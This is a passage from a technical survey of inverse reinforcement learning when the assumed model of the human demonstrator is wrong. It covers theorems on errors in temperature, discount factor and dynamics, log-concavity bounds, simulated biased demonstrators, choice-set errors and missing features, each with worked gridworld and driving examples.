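If the learner assumes the wrong inverse temperature β in the Boltzmann-rational model, the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly. A learner that assumes β = 5 when the demonstrator has β = 10 infers a reward twice as large. In the gridworld, it gives the goal a weight of 2 and the mud a weight of −1, which rank all policies the same way as the true weights of 1 and −0.5. A wrong entropy weight α in the maximum causal entropy model also only rescales the reward. Skalse and Abate proved that, for each model, a wrong value of this parameter is the only kind of misspecification guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

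The guarantee depends on leaving the scale of the reward free. If the learner fixes the goal's weight at 1, it cannot compensate for a wrong β by rescaling every reward. For example, if this learner observes only the first steps, 95 per cent of which go up, it infers a mud weight of −0.83 when it assumes β = 5 and −0.34 when it assumes β = 20.

The temperature must also be the same in every state, so this theorem doesn't cover someone who chooses carefully at some junctions and carelessly at others. A weaker theorem may still apply. Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann learner recovers the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability and the optimal actions most often.

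This condition has a sharp threshold. Suppose a walker who dislikes mud steps into it out of habit on a share h of walks, and otherwise chooses like a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10. The muddy first step has probability h + 0.049(1 − h), which reaches one half when h is about 0.47. The learner still infers that the detour is best when h is below that level, but infers that the direct route is best when h is above it.

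### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee an almost correct reward, even when it predicts behaviour almost correctly. A model is continuous if small enough changes in the reward make only small changes in the policy. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous.

They call g a δ-perturbation of f if the policies f(R) and g(R) are within δ of each other for every reward R. A model is ε-robust to all such perturbations exactly when it turns distant rewards into distant policies:

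d(R₁, R₂) > ε implies that f(R₁) and f(R₂) are more than δ apart.

No continuous model satisfies this for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0.

The proof relies on demonstrators that are nearly indifferent between outcomes. For example, suppose the agent that can stay or switch in states X and Y, with γ = 0.9, earns 0.01 for every step that ends in Y. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 then ends each step in Y with probability 50.25 per cent. If the reward is −0.01 instead, the probability is 49.75 per cent. An error of half a percentage point in the policy can therefore make the learner infer the opposite reward, which is at the maximum STARC distance of 1 from the true reward.

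Requiring larger rewards doesn't exclude such cases, because adding 1 to every reward makes all the numbers about 100 times larger without changing the behaviour. The learner would need to know that the preference is still strong after removing constants and other shaping. A Boltzmann learner would have some protection if the shortest equivalent reward had a length between two known positive limits. Within those limits, rewards more than ε apart produce policies that differ by at least some minimum amount, so a small enough error in the policy could not cause an error above ε in the reward.

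### A slightly wrong discount factor

A wrong discount factor can badly distort the inferred reward even when preferences are strong. Skalse and Abate proved that if the learner and the demonstrator use different discount factors, however close, none of the three standard models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, as long as actions affect what happens next. A STARC distance of 0.5 separates any real preference from complete indifference. Skalse and Abate describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal, although orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart on this scale.

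The cause is potential shaping, which preserves the ranking of policies only for the discount factor used to construct it. Suppose that an agent in s₀ can go to s₂ directly or through s₁. Give s₁ a potential of 1,000 and the other states a potential of zero, and apply shaping with a discount factor of 0.99. The reward for going from s₀ to s₁ rises by 990, and the reward for going from s₁ to s₂ falls by 1,000. The change in the value of the longer route is

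- 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0 at a discount factor of 0.99
- 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10 at a discount factor of 0.98.

The residue is (γ₁ − γ₂) times the potential, or 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If the direct route was originally better by 5, the shaped reward makes the longer route better by 5 at a discount factor of 0.98. A learner that assumes 0.99 cannot choose between the original reward and the shaped one.

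Larger potentials leave larger residues, and negating a potential reverses the residue's sign. The rewards that fit at a discount of 0.99 therefore include pairs that are almost opposites at 0.98, and the true reward cannot be close to both. Evaluating the rewards at 0.99 doesn't solve the problem, because many true rewards produce the same behaviour in a demonstrator who discounts at 0.98, and some of those are almost opposites at 0.99.

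### Slightly wrong dynamics

Skalse and Abate proved the same result for incorrect transition probabilities, even when the error affects only one action in one state. Here the cause is redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average.

Their example is a grid whose opposite edges connect. In the slippery version, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. The two reward functions below have the properties they describe.

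| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both reward A and reward B, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Under both, trying to go left is worth −1 and trying to go up or down is worth 0, so a demonstrator behaves identically under A and B. If every move succeeds, however, A rewards going right and B rewards going left. A learner that wrongly assumes that every move succeeds will infer the same reward from both demonstrators, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

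### What restricting the reward can achieve

These theorems allow any reward function. Knowing more about the true reward helps only if the rewards the learner can return are restricted in the same way. Otherwise, every true reward still has a distant alternative that explains the behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate give two examples of such restrictions. If only one transition can carry a reward, no two candidate rewards differ by shaping, and if the reward depends only on the state and action, no two differ by redistribution.

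Wrong dynamics can still cause errors when rewards are restricted to states and actions. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and averaging this term over the next state s′ gives another reward that depends only on the state and action. The average depends on the transition probabilities, so a reward that is equivalent to the original under the assumed dynamics may not be equivalent under the real ones.

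Limiting the size of rewards does little in a large environment. For example, an agent might move at most one cell per step along a corridor of 201 cells, whose potentials rise steadily from −100 at one end to 100 at the other. Shaping with a discount factor of 0.99 changes no reward by more than 2. But if the discount factor is actually 0.98, the same shaping leaves a residue of −1 per step at the low-potential end and 1 per step at the high-potential end.

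A short list of known features can help much more. Suppose the learner in the gridworld knows that the goal's weight is 1 and β is 10, and again observes that 95 per cent of first steps go up. The demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9.

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred weight of mud |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0.89 | −0.52 |
| 0.80 | −0.66 |
| 0.70 | −0.78 |

The error grows gradually because each mud weight implies a different frequency of muddy first steps, which rules out shaping. The learner is protected in this way because it assumes the demonstrator cares only about the goal and the mud.

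### A bound on the average error

The reward is described by a list of parameters θ, and the learner chooses the parameters θ̃ that make the demonstrations most probable under its assumed policy model π̃. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward by the squared Euclidean distance ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² from the true parameters θ\*, and the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the model gives less probability to actions the demonstrator takes.

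Their first theorem is that for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. They state that the squared error can always exceed half the largest squared distance between two permitted parameters. That fraction is too high. If the parameter θ can range from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.25, but the theorem says it can exceed 0.5. Their construction does give errors of about a quarter of the largest squared distance.

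Hong and colleagues illustrate the construction with actions a between 0 and 1 and a reward of a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), which is highest when a equals θ. The demonstrator has a true θ near 0 but overvalues a tiny interval around one action near 1, which makes actions there a billion times more probable relative to the others. A learner that observes only this action infers a θ near 1. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the demonstrator chooses from it about 0.06 per cent of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.01. The observed action is the demonstrator's most likely one, but it is very unrepresentative. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, because the fault has to coincide exactly with the actions in the data.

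Their positive theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the parameters change, with a curvature of at least c > 0:

log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + ∇log π(a | s; θ)·(θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

The expected error then satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π\*(· | s; θ\*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ\*)) ],

where π\* is the demonstrator's policy and the average on the right weights states by how often the demonstrator visits them.

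With unlimited data, we can derive this in two steps. Let L(θ) be the average of −log π̃(a | s; θ) over the demonstrator's actions. Since θ̃ minimises L and the curvature is at least c, L(θ\*) exceeds L(θ̃) by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖². This difference is at most the KL divergence, because no model predicts the demonstrator's actions better than the demonstrator's own probabilities do.

For the walker who steps into the mud out of habit on half of all walks, the KL divergence at the true weight is 0.91. If the learner allows mud weights between −0.5 and 0, c is 3.8, so the squared error is at most 0.48. The inferred weight of −0.16 has a squared error of 0.12. If the learner allows weights down to −1, c falls to 0.047, because a demonstrator who hates mud that much almost never enters it, so its behaviour gives little information about the exact weight. The bound rises to 39, although no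 squared error in that range can exceed 1.

Two corollaries bound the KL divergence for particular faults, where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest size of a reward. The first covers demonstrators with false beliefs about the dynamics, such as people who underestimate how much depends on chance:

KL divergence ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities of the next states for any action. The other covers short-sighted demonstrators, who use a discount factor γ\* below the assumed γ̃:

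KL divergence ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)).

With four actions and rewards of at most 1, the corollary's limit for short-sightedness is 0.31 when the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.49, and 400 when they are 0.99 and 0.98. The divergence between the two policies in the second case can never exceed about 201, so the corollary gives no information in the case where Skalse and Abate's warning is most relevant. In Hong and colleagues' simulations and human data, though, more accurate models gave smaller reward errors.

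### A wrong temperature with limited data

A recent bound deals with limited demonstrations as well as a wrong temperature. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the environments in which to observe a maximum causal entropy demonstrator. If the demonstrator's inverse temperature is β_E and the learner assumes β, the demonstrations point to the true reward multiplied by β_E/β. Judged by the true reward and the assumed β, the demonstrator's own loss is at most

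(β_E/β − 1)² × M,

where M measures how strongly the policy responds to the scale of the reward in the most sensitive environment. A mismatch of 10 per cent gives at most 0.01M, and one of 20 per cent gives at most 0.04M. The learner's loss is at most a constant times the sum of the demonstrator's loss and a sampling error that shrinks with more data. More demonstrations cannot remove the part due to the temperature.

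This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong temperature preserves the ranking. Villin and colleagues include the entropy bonus in a policy's value. Multiplying the reward changes its weight relative to that bonus, so the learner's policy becomes too random or not random enough. A learner that plans for reward alone avoids this loss.

The proof covers only very small mismatches, though larger ones may still do little harm. Apart from differences that cannot be detected from behaviour, the true and rescaled parameters must differ by no more than 1/(βBH(H + 1)), where B is the limit on feature size and H is the number of steps. The paper's experiments use β = 20, B = 1 and H = 100. With these values and true parameters of length 1, the assumed temperature would have to be right to within about 0.0005 per cent.

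### Why the two groups disagree

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | The worst pair of rewards | The average over demonstrations, for one true reward |
| Permitted rewards | All reward functions in the main theorems | A family described by parameters |
| If several rewards fit | The differences between them count as error | The theorem assumes that only one fits |
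| Measure of error | STARC distance | Squared Euclidean distance between parameters |

Much of the disagreement arises because the proofs treat ambiguity differently. If shaping can turn one permitted reward into another, moving between them does not change the probability of the demonstrations. The curvature c is then zero, and Hong and colleagues' bound does not apply. Their positive theorem therefore excludes the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate use to prove that errors in the discount factor can be so damaging.

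The measure of error matters too. Hong and colleagues chose parameter distance because the learner may not know where it will use the reward, and a small disagreement can cause a large loss in some environments. They acknowledge that a small change in the parameters may also greatly change the reward. By their measure, the rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 in the two-state example are nearly identical.

Skalse and Abate object that a unique best reward is rare in practice and that Hong and colleagues leave strong log-concavity largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in a three-by-three grid. Moving up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and it is the best action only when θ is below 4 or above 6. A demonstrator who moves up could therefore have either a low or a high θ, and an average of the two would be wrong.

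### Which conditions an application could meet

The published condition requires strong log-concavity for every action in every state. With four actions, only three probabilities in each state can vary independently, so behaviour there cannot respond separately to more than three parameters, and the condition fails when there are more. The two-step argument above requires the curvature only on average over the states the demonstrator visits, which is much easier to satisfy. A learner can estimate that average from its own model and the demonstrations.

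The KL divergence is harder to estimate because the bound uses its value at the true parameters, which the learner does not know. A good fit at the inferred parameters does not guarantee a small divergence at the true ones, as the example of the walker with the muddy habit shows. Researchers could measure the divergence by giving people tasks with known rewards, but they would have to assume that people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

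A researcher can know the dynamics of a computer game or simulator exactly, but usually not the demonstrator's discount factor or beliefs about those dynamics. A learner that can return any reward therefore has no worst-case protection against small errors in either. If the reward uses only a few features, the researcher can rerun the inference under several plausible discount factors, as in the gridworld table, to see how sensitive the result is to that choice, but this doesn't test whether the features are right.

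### When the form of irrationality is unknown

A learner could try to infer the behavioural model along with the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that preferring simple combinations of model and reward always leaves degenerate solutions that fail to separate the two.

Suppose that a walker always takes the muddy direct route. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

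- The walker wants nothing and takes this route regardless of the reward.
- The walker always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, and gets 1 for each step on the route and 0 for any other step.
- The walker always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward, and gets −1 for each step on the route and 0 for any other step.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the degenerate ones. Each consists of a description of the behaviour plus a short, fixed rule. The true behavioural model and reward also determine the behaviour, so describing the behaviour never takes much more information than describing that model and reward. The degenerate explanations are therefore at most a fixed amount more complex than the true one, and they may be simpler. Observing the walker in more environments doesn't solve the problem, because all three can be extended to cover whatever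 it does there.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are claims about what people want, or about what counts as a mistake, that observation alone cannot establish. For example, a learner might assume that people who express regret about a choice made a mistake. Syed and Schapire require the researcher to state which features are good, which serves a similar purpose.

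Another reply is to allow only particular kinds of irrationality. Suppose the learner knows that the walker's only fault is habitually stepping right on a fixed share of walks, that β is 10 and that the goal's weight is 1. When the mud is dry and carries no penalty, the walker steps right 91 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann demonstrator without the habit would do so 82 per cent of the time, so the habit must occur on half of all walks. The learner can then infer the correct mud weight of −0.5 from the 52 per cent of walks on which the walker steps right when the mud is wet.

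This works because the learner assumes that the habit is equally strong in both conditions. If the walker followed it on 49 per cent of wet walks, the learner would infer a weight of −0.56. Below about 47 per cent, no mud weight would fit the data. That would show that the learner's model was wrong, but not whether the error was in the habit, the temperature or the features.

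## Simulated demonstrators with known faults

The theorems bound the error that a wrong behavioural model can cause, but they do not measure it for ordinary faults such as impatience or overconfidence. Simulations can measure it by giving a demonstrator one such fault and plotting how the error of a method that assumes near-optimality changes with the size of the fault.

For example, suppose a short-sighted walker in the gridworld chooses first steps like a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10, but with a discount factor below 0.9. The learner is given β and the goal's weight of 1, and has enough walks to determine how often each first step occurs, but it wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The KL divergence compares the walker's first steps with those the learner's model predicts at the true mud weight of −0.5.

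| Walker's discount factor | First steps upward | KL divergence | Inferred mud weight | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 0.08 | −0.36 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 73% | 0.26 | −0.28 | 0.047 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.067 |

Impatience brings the values of the two routes closer, so the walker steps into the mud more often and the learner infers that mud matters less. Between the second row and the last, the divergence grows by a factor of 5.6 and the squared error by a factor of 3.4. The value loss is zero in every row because all these weights still produce a policy that takes the detour, or crosses the mud if the upper middle cell is blocked.

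### One fault and one unknown

Hong and colleagues followed their theorems with simulations of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They used three 8-by-4 grids with walls, lava, a goal worth 3 and a waypoint worth 1. An agent that enters the waypoint stays there, so it must choose between a modest reward nearby and a larger one beyond the lava. Moves go astray 30 per cent of the time. The learner knows everything except the goal's reward, for which it considers 64 values between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues calculated exactly how often the demonstrator visits each cell, so there is no sampling error.

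One group of demonstrators underestimated how often moves go astray. They headed past the lava for the goal even when the waypoint was close and safe, which looks like a stronger desire for the goal. Another group had a discount factor below the true 0.98 and settled for the waypoint, which looks like a weaker desire. For each fault, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one. In one grid, the error and the divergence both rose especially fast as the false belief grew, so the divergence was a better guide to the error than the size of the false belief.

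The pattern also held in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown is the pad's horizontal position. Some demonstrators misjudged how much sideways acceleration a unit of power produces and came down short of the pad. Others had stopped training early and so flew like beginners.

Each of these tasks has only one unknown reward parameter, which makes the results more encouraging than they would otherwise be. The learner cannot mistakenly attribute the behaviour to a second feature, and shaping cannot turn one candidate reward into another. The permitted range also limits the error. With a true value of 3 and candidates from 1 to 4, the squared error cannot exceed 4, so the curve must flatten eventually. In Lunar Lander the parameter is a destination, and a flight path shows a destination more directly than it shows how someone trades one aim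 against another.

### Faults that help when the learner knows them

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) covered a wider range of faults. They took the equation that defines optimal values and changed one part at a time.

| Fault | What changes |
|---|---|
| Random error | Boltzmann choice replaces the best action |
| Misjudged control | Outcomes seem more predictable, or less, than they are |
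| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes, or bad ones, seem likelier than they are |
| Prospect bias | Large rewards count less than proportionally, and losses and gains have different weights |
| Attention to peaks | The largest reward on a path replaces the total |
| Low discount factor | Later rewards count for too little |
| Short horizon | Rewards more than h steps away count for nothing |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounting is steep at first and shallow later |

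The main test used 20 random environments with 10 states and 64 candidate rewards. The learner computed an exact posterior from up to 30 steps of behaviour, and its score was the log loss, the average of −log P(true reward). Spreading belief evenly over the 64 candidates gives a log loss of 4.16.

The learner's log loss varied between faults when the learner knew the fault, but it rose far more when the learner treated every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The learner could even do worse than if it had kept its prior. In one grid, for instance, a demonstrator with a short horizon goes to a nearby reward because a better one is beyond its horizon. A Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. The learner often did better than under the Boltzmann assumption if it knew the kind of fault but not its exact size, or even if it mistook a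 low discount factor for a short horizon or the reverse.

Chan and colleagues also found that a fault can make behaviour more informative if the learner models it correctly. With 30 steps of data, every fault except prospect bias had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than a perfectly rational demonstrator. Optimism gave the lowest loss, followed by a setting of misjudged control in which the demonstrator overestimated how random outcomes were.

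Suppose that the mud's weight in the gridworld is −0.3 and that walkers make no random errors. A walker with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the detour, which shows only that the weight is below −0.171. A walker with a discount factor of 0.5 takes the direct route, which shows that the weight is above −0.375. A learner given both discount factors can place the weight between −0.375 and −0.171. A learner that assumes 0.9 for the second walker will wrongly infer that the weight is above −0.171.

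Chan and colleagues got similar results in a driving simulation, where they varied how many steps ahead the driver plans. The driver wants to merge between two cars, and the learner must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss, Bayesian IRL | Cosine similarity to true weights | Return from inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
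| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The last two columns come from a maximum likelihood method, and a return of 1 is optimal. For the most far-sighted driver, the Bayesian learner's log loss was close to 1.386, the value for guessing uniformly among four rewards, so it learned almost nothing from that driver. That driver merged between the cars whatever the weight on speed, while drivers who planned 3 or 5 steps ahead left the road to overtake when the weight was high enough. The similarity of 0.999 needs some caution because the maximum likelihood search began at the true weights. It shows that the estimate stayed close to them, which is easier than finding them from a different starting point.

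Chan and colleagues proved that the advantage has no upper limit in principle. Suppose one action is worth a whole number θ and the other is worth 0. A rational demonstrator always takes the first, while a Boltzmann demonstrator's error rate differs for every θ. The proof assumes the learner knows the policy exactly. With β = 1, a demonstrator errs about once in 8,000 choices if θ is 9 and once in 22,000 if θ is 10, so telling the two apart would take a very long record of choices.

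### Options the person did not have

A learner with a correct model of how someone chooses can still be wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping keeps them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they prefer bright wrapping and high prices.

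The simulation used four 20 by 20 grids with lava, where the learner had to infer the penalties for lava and for time. The demonstrator picked the best route from its own list of routes, and the learner interpreted that choice using a different list. The last column shows how much true reward the learner lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one. A negative number means the wrong list helped.

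| Error in the learner's list | Could the person choose the best route? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out routes the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds routes the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds routes the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

Freedman and colleagues proved why the first two rows are mirror images. If the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the two lists turns any loss into an equal gain. The average loss is therefore zero when both directions of error are equally likely, although a particular wrong list can still cause a loss.

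In the bottom row, the largest loss was 24.7. The worst cases arise when the person's choice is the worst item on the learner's list. Suppose someone can take only two long routes through lava and picks the slightly less bad one. If the learner's list leaves out the other bad route and includes several short, safe ones, the learner will take the choice as evidence that the person likes lava and long walks, which is the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners err towards long lists. A long list may still contain routes the person could not take, but it is more likely to include something worse than the route they took.

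Most of the lists were random, but in one further test the demonstrator considered only routes that end at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The learner assumed that the demonstrator had considered and rejected this route, and lost 0.666 as a result.

### Demonstrations from a different environment

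*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a demonstrator who is optimal in its own environment and a learner who has to act in a different one. For example, one car might learn from another with different brakes. The learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL and tries to visit each state as often as the demonstrator did.

Their smallest example has a start state, a good end state worth 1 per step and a bad one worth −1. In the demonstrator's environment, the right action leads to the good state 90 per cent of the time and to the bad one 10 per cent. In the learner's environment, it always leads to the good state. To match the demonstrator's visits, the learner has to choose the wrong action on 10 per cent of runs, even though the demonstrator reached the bad state only by chance. With γ = 0.9, the learner's return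 is 7.2 instead of 9.

Viano and colleagues proved that the loss from such a mismatch is at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where d is the largest total difference between the two environments' next-state probabilities for any action. They call the bound tight. The loss in the example does grow in proportion to d, but the bound comes to 18, ten times the actual loss of 1.8 and as large as the difference between the best and worst policies.

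Their remedy adds an imaginary opponent that takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst possible move. Together, the learner and the opponent match how often the demonstrator visits each state. In the example, if the opponent acts 10 per cent of the time, it accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner can always choose the right action.

In five kinds of grid, the standard method earned less as the demonstrator's environment became noisier than the learner's, while the version with an opponent stayed closer to the best possible result. The version with an opponent sometimes did slightly worse when the demonstrator's environment had little noise. The main comparison favours this version because Viano and colleagues reported the opponent strength that performed best under the true reward. A user would have to choose the strength by estimating the mismatch, and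 if the opponent is too weak, performance declines much as it does with the standard method.

### Learning the fault from data

If a wrong model does so much harm, the learner might do better to infer the fault from the demonstrations. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to model the demonstrator's planning. The network takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Once the network imitates the demonstrator, the learner can hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the observed one.

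Since behaviour alone cannot separate a fault from a preference, the method needs assumptions. Both versions assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. One also assumes that the learner knows the reward in some tasks, and trains the network on 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, which come from those tasks. The other also assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal agents and then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

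The tests used 14 by 14 grids and 12 demonstrators. Six had no random error: one was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically, one was short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. The other six were the same demonstrators with Boltzmann noise. The table shows the average published result for each group, as a percentage of the maximum possible reward.

| Model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
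|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network learned without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact near-optimal planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Without known rewards, learning the fault beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by 0.4 points for demonstrators without noise and by 1.0 point for noisy ones. Nearly all its advantage in the last column comes from not having to decide in advance whether the demonstrator is noisy. Known rewards added about 7 points for noisy demonstrators and nothing for the others.

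Using a learned network instead of an exact planner lowered the score. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered a reward that earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum, compared with 86.9 and 88.5 per cent for the two learned networks. The exact planner also did better for faulty demonstrators without noise, although it ignored the fault. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work in such cases because a demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and a high score requires knowing little else.

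The second version had to start near optimality to infer useful rewards. Without that step, the inferred rewards earned 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Judging the two variants by their predictions would have favoured the worse reward, because the variant without that step predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions in grids with new walls 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the one that started near optimality.

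Chan and colleagues later compared wrong models of the demonstrator with perfect ones, using exact planning in the small environments to avoid the network's errors. The perfect models produced a large gain, so the limited benefit in 2019 was due more to the difficulty of learning the fault than to a lack of room for improvement.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

The Lunar Lander beginners had a fixed policy, but real beginners improve while they are being observed, so their policy changes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved what an observer can infer about such beginners under two assumptions.

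Under the weaker assumption, the demonstrator's average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero. When the demonstrator repeatedly chooses from the same options, the observer can predict that the latest choice is the best one. The observer's total shortfall is at most one more than the demonstrator's. But no method can guarantee learning how much better the best option is than the others. Someone who tries several kinds of film and settles on thrillers might do so whether comedies are nearly as good or much worse.

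The stronger assumption is that the demonstrator makes Boltzmann choices using estimates that approach the true rewards. The observer can then infer the rewards from the frequency of past choices. Early choices distort the frequencies, but they make up a smaller share as more choices are recorded. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error tends to zero if the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards.

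Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, instead try to recover what the demonstrator believes at each moment, which may be wrong. The demonstrator repeatedly picks from a few options with uncertain payoffs, and the observer sees the picks but not the payoffs. The assumed choice rule is

p_a = v( (μ_a − κ) / σ_a ),

where μ_a is the demonstrator's estimate of option a, σ_a is its uncertainty about that estimate, v is a known increasing function and κ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Inverting v gives the believed gap between options b and a:

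μ_b − μ_a = σ_b v⁻¹(p_b) − σ_a v⁻¹(p_a).

The observer can calculate each σ without seeing any payoffs, because σ depends only on the payoff noise, the demonstrator's prior variance and how many times the demonstrator has tried the option.

An observer that assumes the wrong prior variance gets σ wrong, but the error soon becomes small. Suppose the demonstrator has tried two options equally often, v is the normal distribution function, and the noise and prior variances are all 1. If the observer assumes that one prior variance is 4, it overestimates the gap by 13 per cent after one trial of each option and by 2 per cent after ten. Petriconi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with four options and 2,000 rounds, where they made one prior variance up to four times too large or too small. The errors were largest early on, and a wrong variance for the best option mattered most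 because that option is part of every comparison.

Petriconi and colleagues also tested a wrong choice rule by using one function v to generate the picks and another to invert them. The error stayed bounded but did not disappear. They then used three standard exploration algorithms as demonstrators. Of these, Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is best, gave the smallest errors in the problems with two and four options. These tests cover only moderate faults, because the researchers kept only the runs in which every choice probability stayed within 0.2 of the assumed rule's. They also gave the observer the exact probabilities, which in practice it would have to estimate from the picks.

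Both papers face the same difficulty. A demonstrator's hesitation shows how it compares its options, but it stops hesitating once it has finished learning.

### Faults that the experimenter chose

Chan and colleagues simulated their demonstrators partly because an experimenter cannot give a real person just one fault. But a simulated demonstrator has only the faults the experimenter thought to include, and in most of these studies it otherwise plans perfectly. Real people may have faults that psychologists have not yet described.

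When a demonstrator has more than one fault, one can also offset another. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, the exact near-optimal planner recovered 87.5 per cent of the possible reward from a short-sighted demonstrator, 8.7 per cent from a noisy one, and 83.4 per cent from one with both faults. Adding short-sightedness therefore removed most of the harm that noise did on its own.

The studies also offer little help in choosing an IRL method, because few of them test several methods on the same fault. Hong and colleagues used maximum likelihood throughout, and Freedman and colleagues used Bayesian inference. Viano and colleagues compared standard methods with robust versions of them, and Shah and colleagues varied the assumed demonstrator while mostly keeping one inference algorithm. The driving experiment tested two different methods on the same short-sighted drivers, but both methods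 had each driver's planning horizon as an input.

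## Experiments with missing or wrong features

A learner with an accurate model of how someone chooses can still infer the wrong reward if its features leave out something the person cares about. It then attributes the effect of the missing feature to any available features that vary with it. The mistake may do little harm where the demonstrations took place, and show up only when those features stop varying with the missing one.

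### A driver who avoids lorries

Suppose a driver picks the left or right lane on each stretch of a motorway. The driver gets a reward of 1 for using the right lane and −3 for sharing a lane with a lorry, and chooses like a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1. Each stretch independently has a 90 per cent chance of a lorry in the right lane. Otherwise, the road is empty.

The driver chooses the right lane 12 per cent of the time when it contains a lorry, 73 per cent when it doesn't, and 18 per cent overall. A learner given β but only a right-lane feature will assign that feature a weight of ln(0.1804/0.8196) = −1.51. The negative weight implies that the driver dislikes the right lane, when the driver actually prefers it unless it contains a lorry.

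A car that plans with this weight always keeps left. The next table gives its true reward per stretch on three roads.

| Road | Always keeping left | Best possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No lorries | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lorries in the left lane on 90% of stretches | −2.7 | 1 | 3.7 |

Avoiding the right lane works almost as well as avoiding lorries on the original road, but on the third road it puts the car behind a lorry nine times out of ten.

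A missing feature has a different effect when it does not vary with the available ones. If every stretch has a lorry, and lorries are in each lane equally often, the driver uses the right lane 55 per cent of the time and the learner infers a weight of 0.20. The sign is correct, but the inferred preference is only a fifth of its true strength because the learner treats the driver's reactions to lorries as randomness.

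### What the residual bound protects

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng considered what happens to their algorithm when the features capture the true reward only partly:

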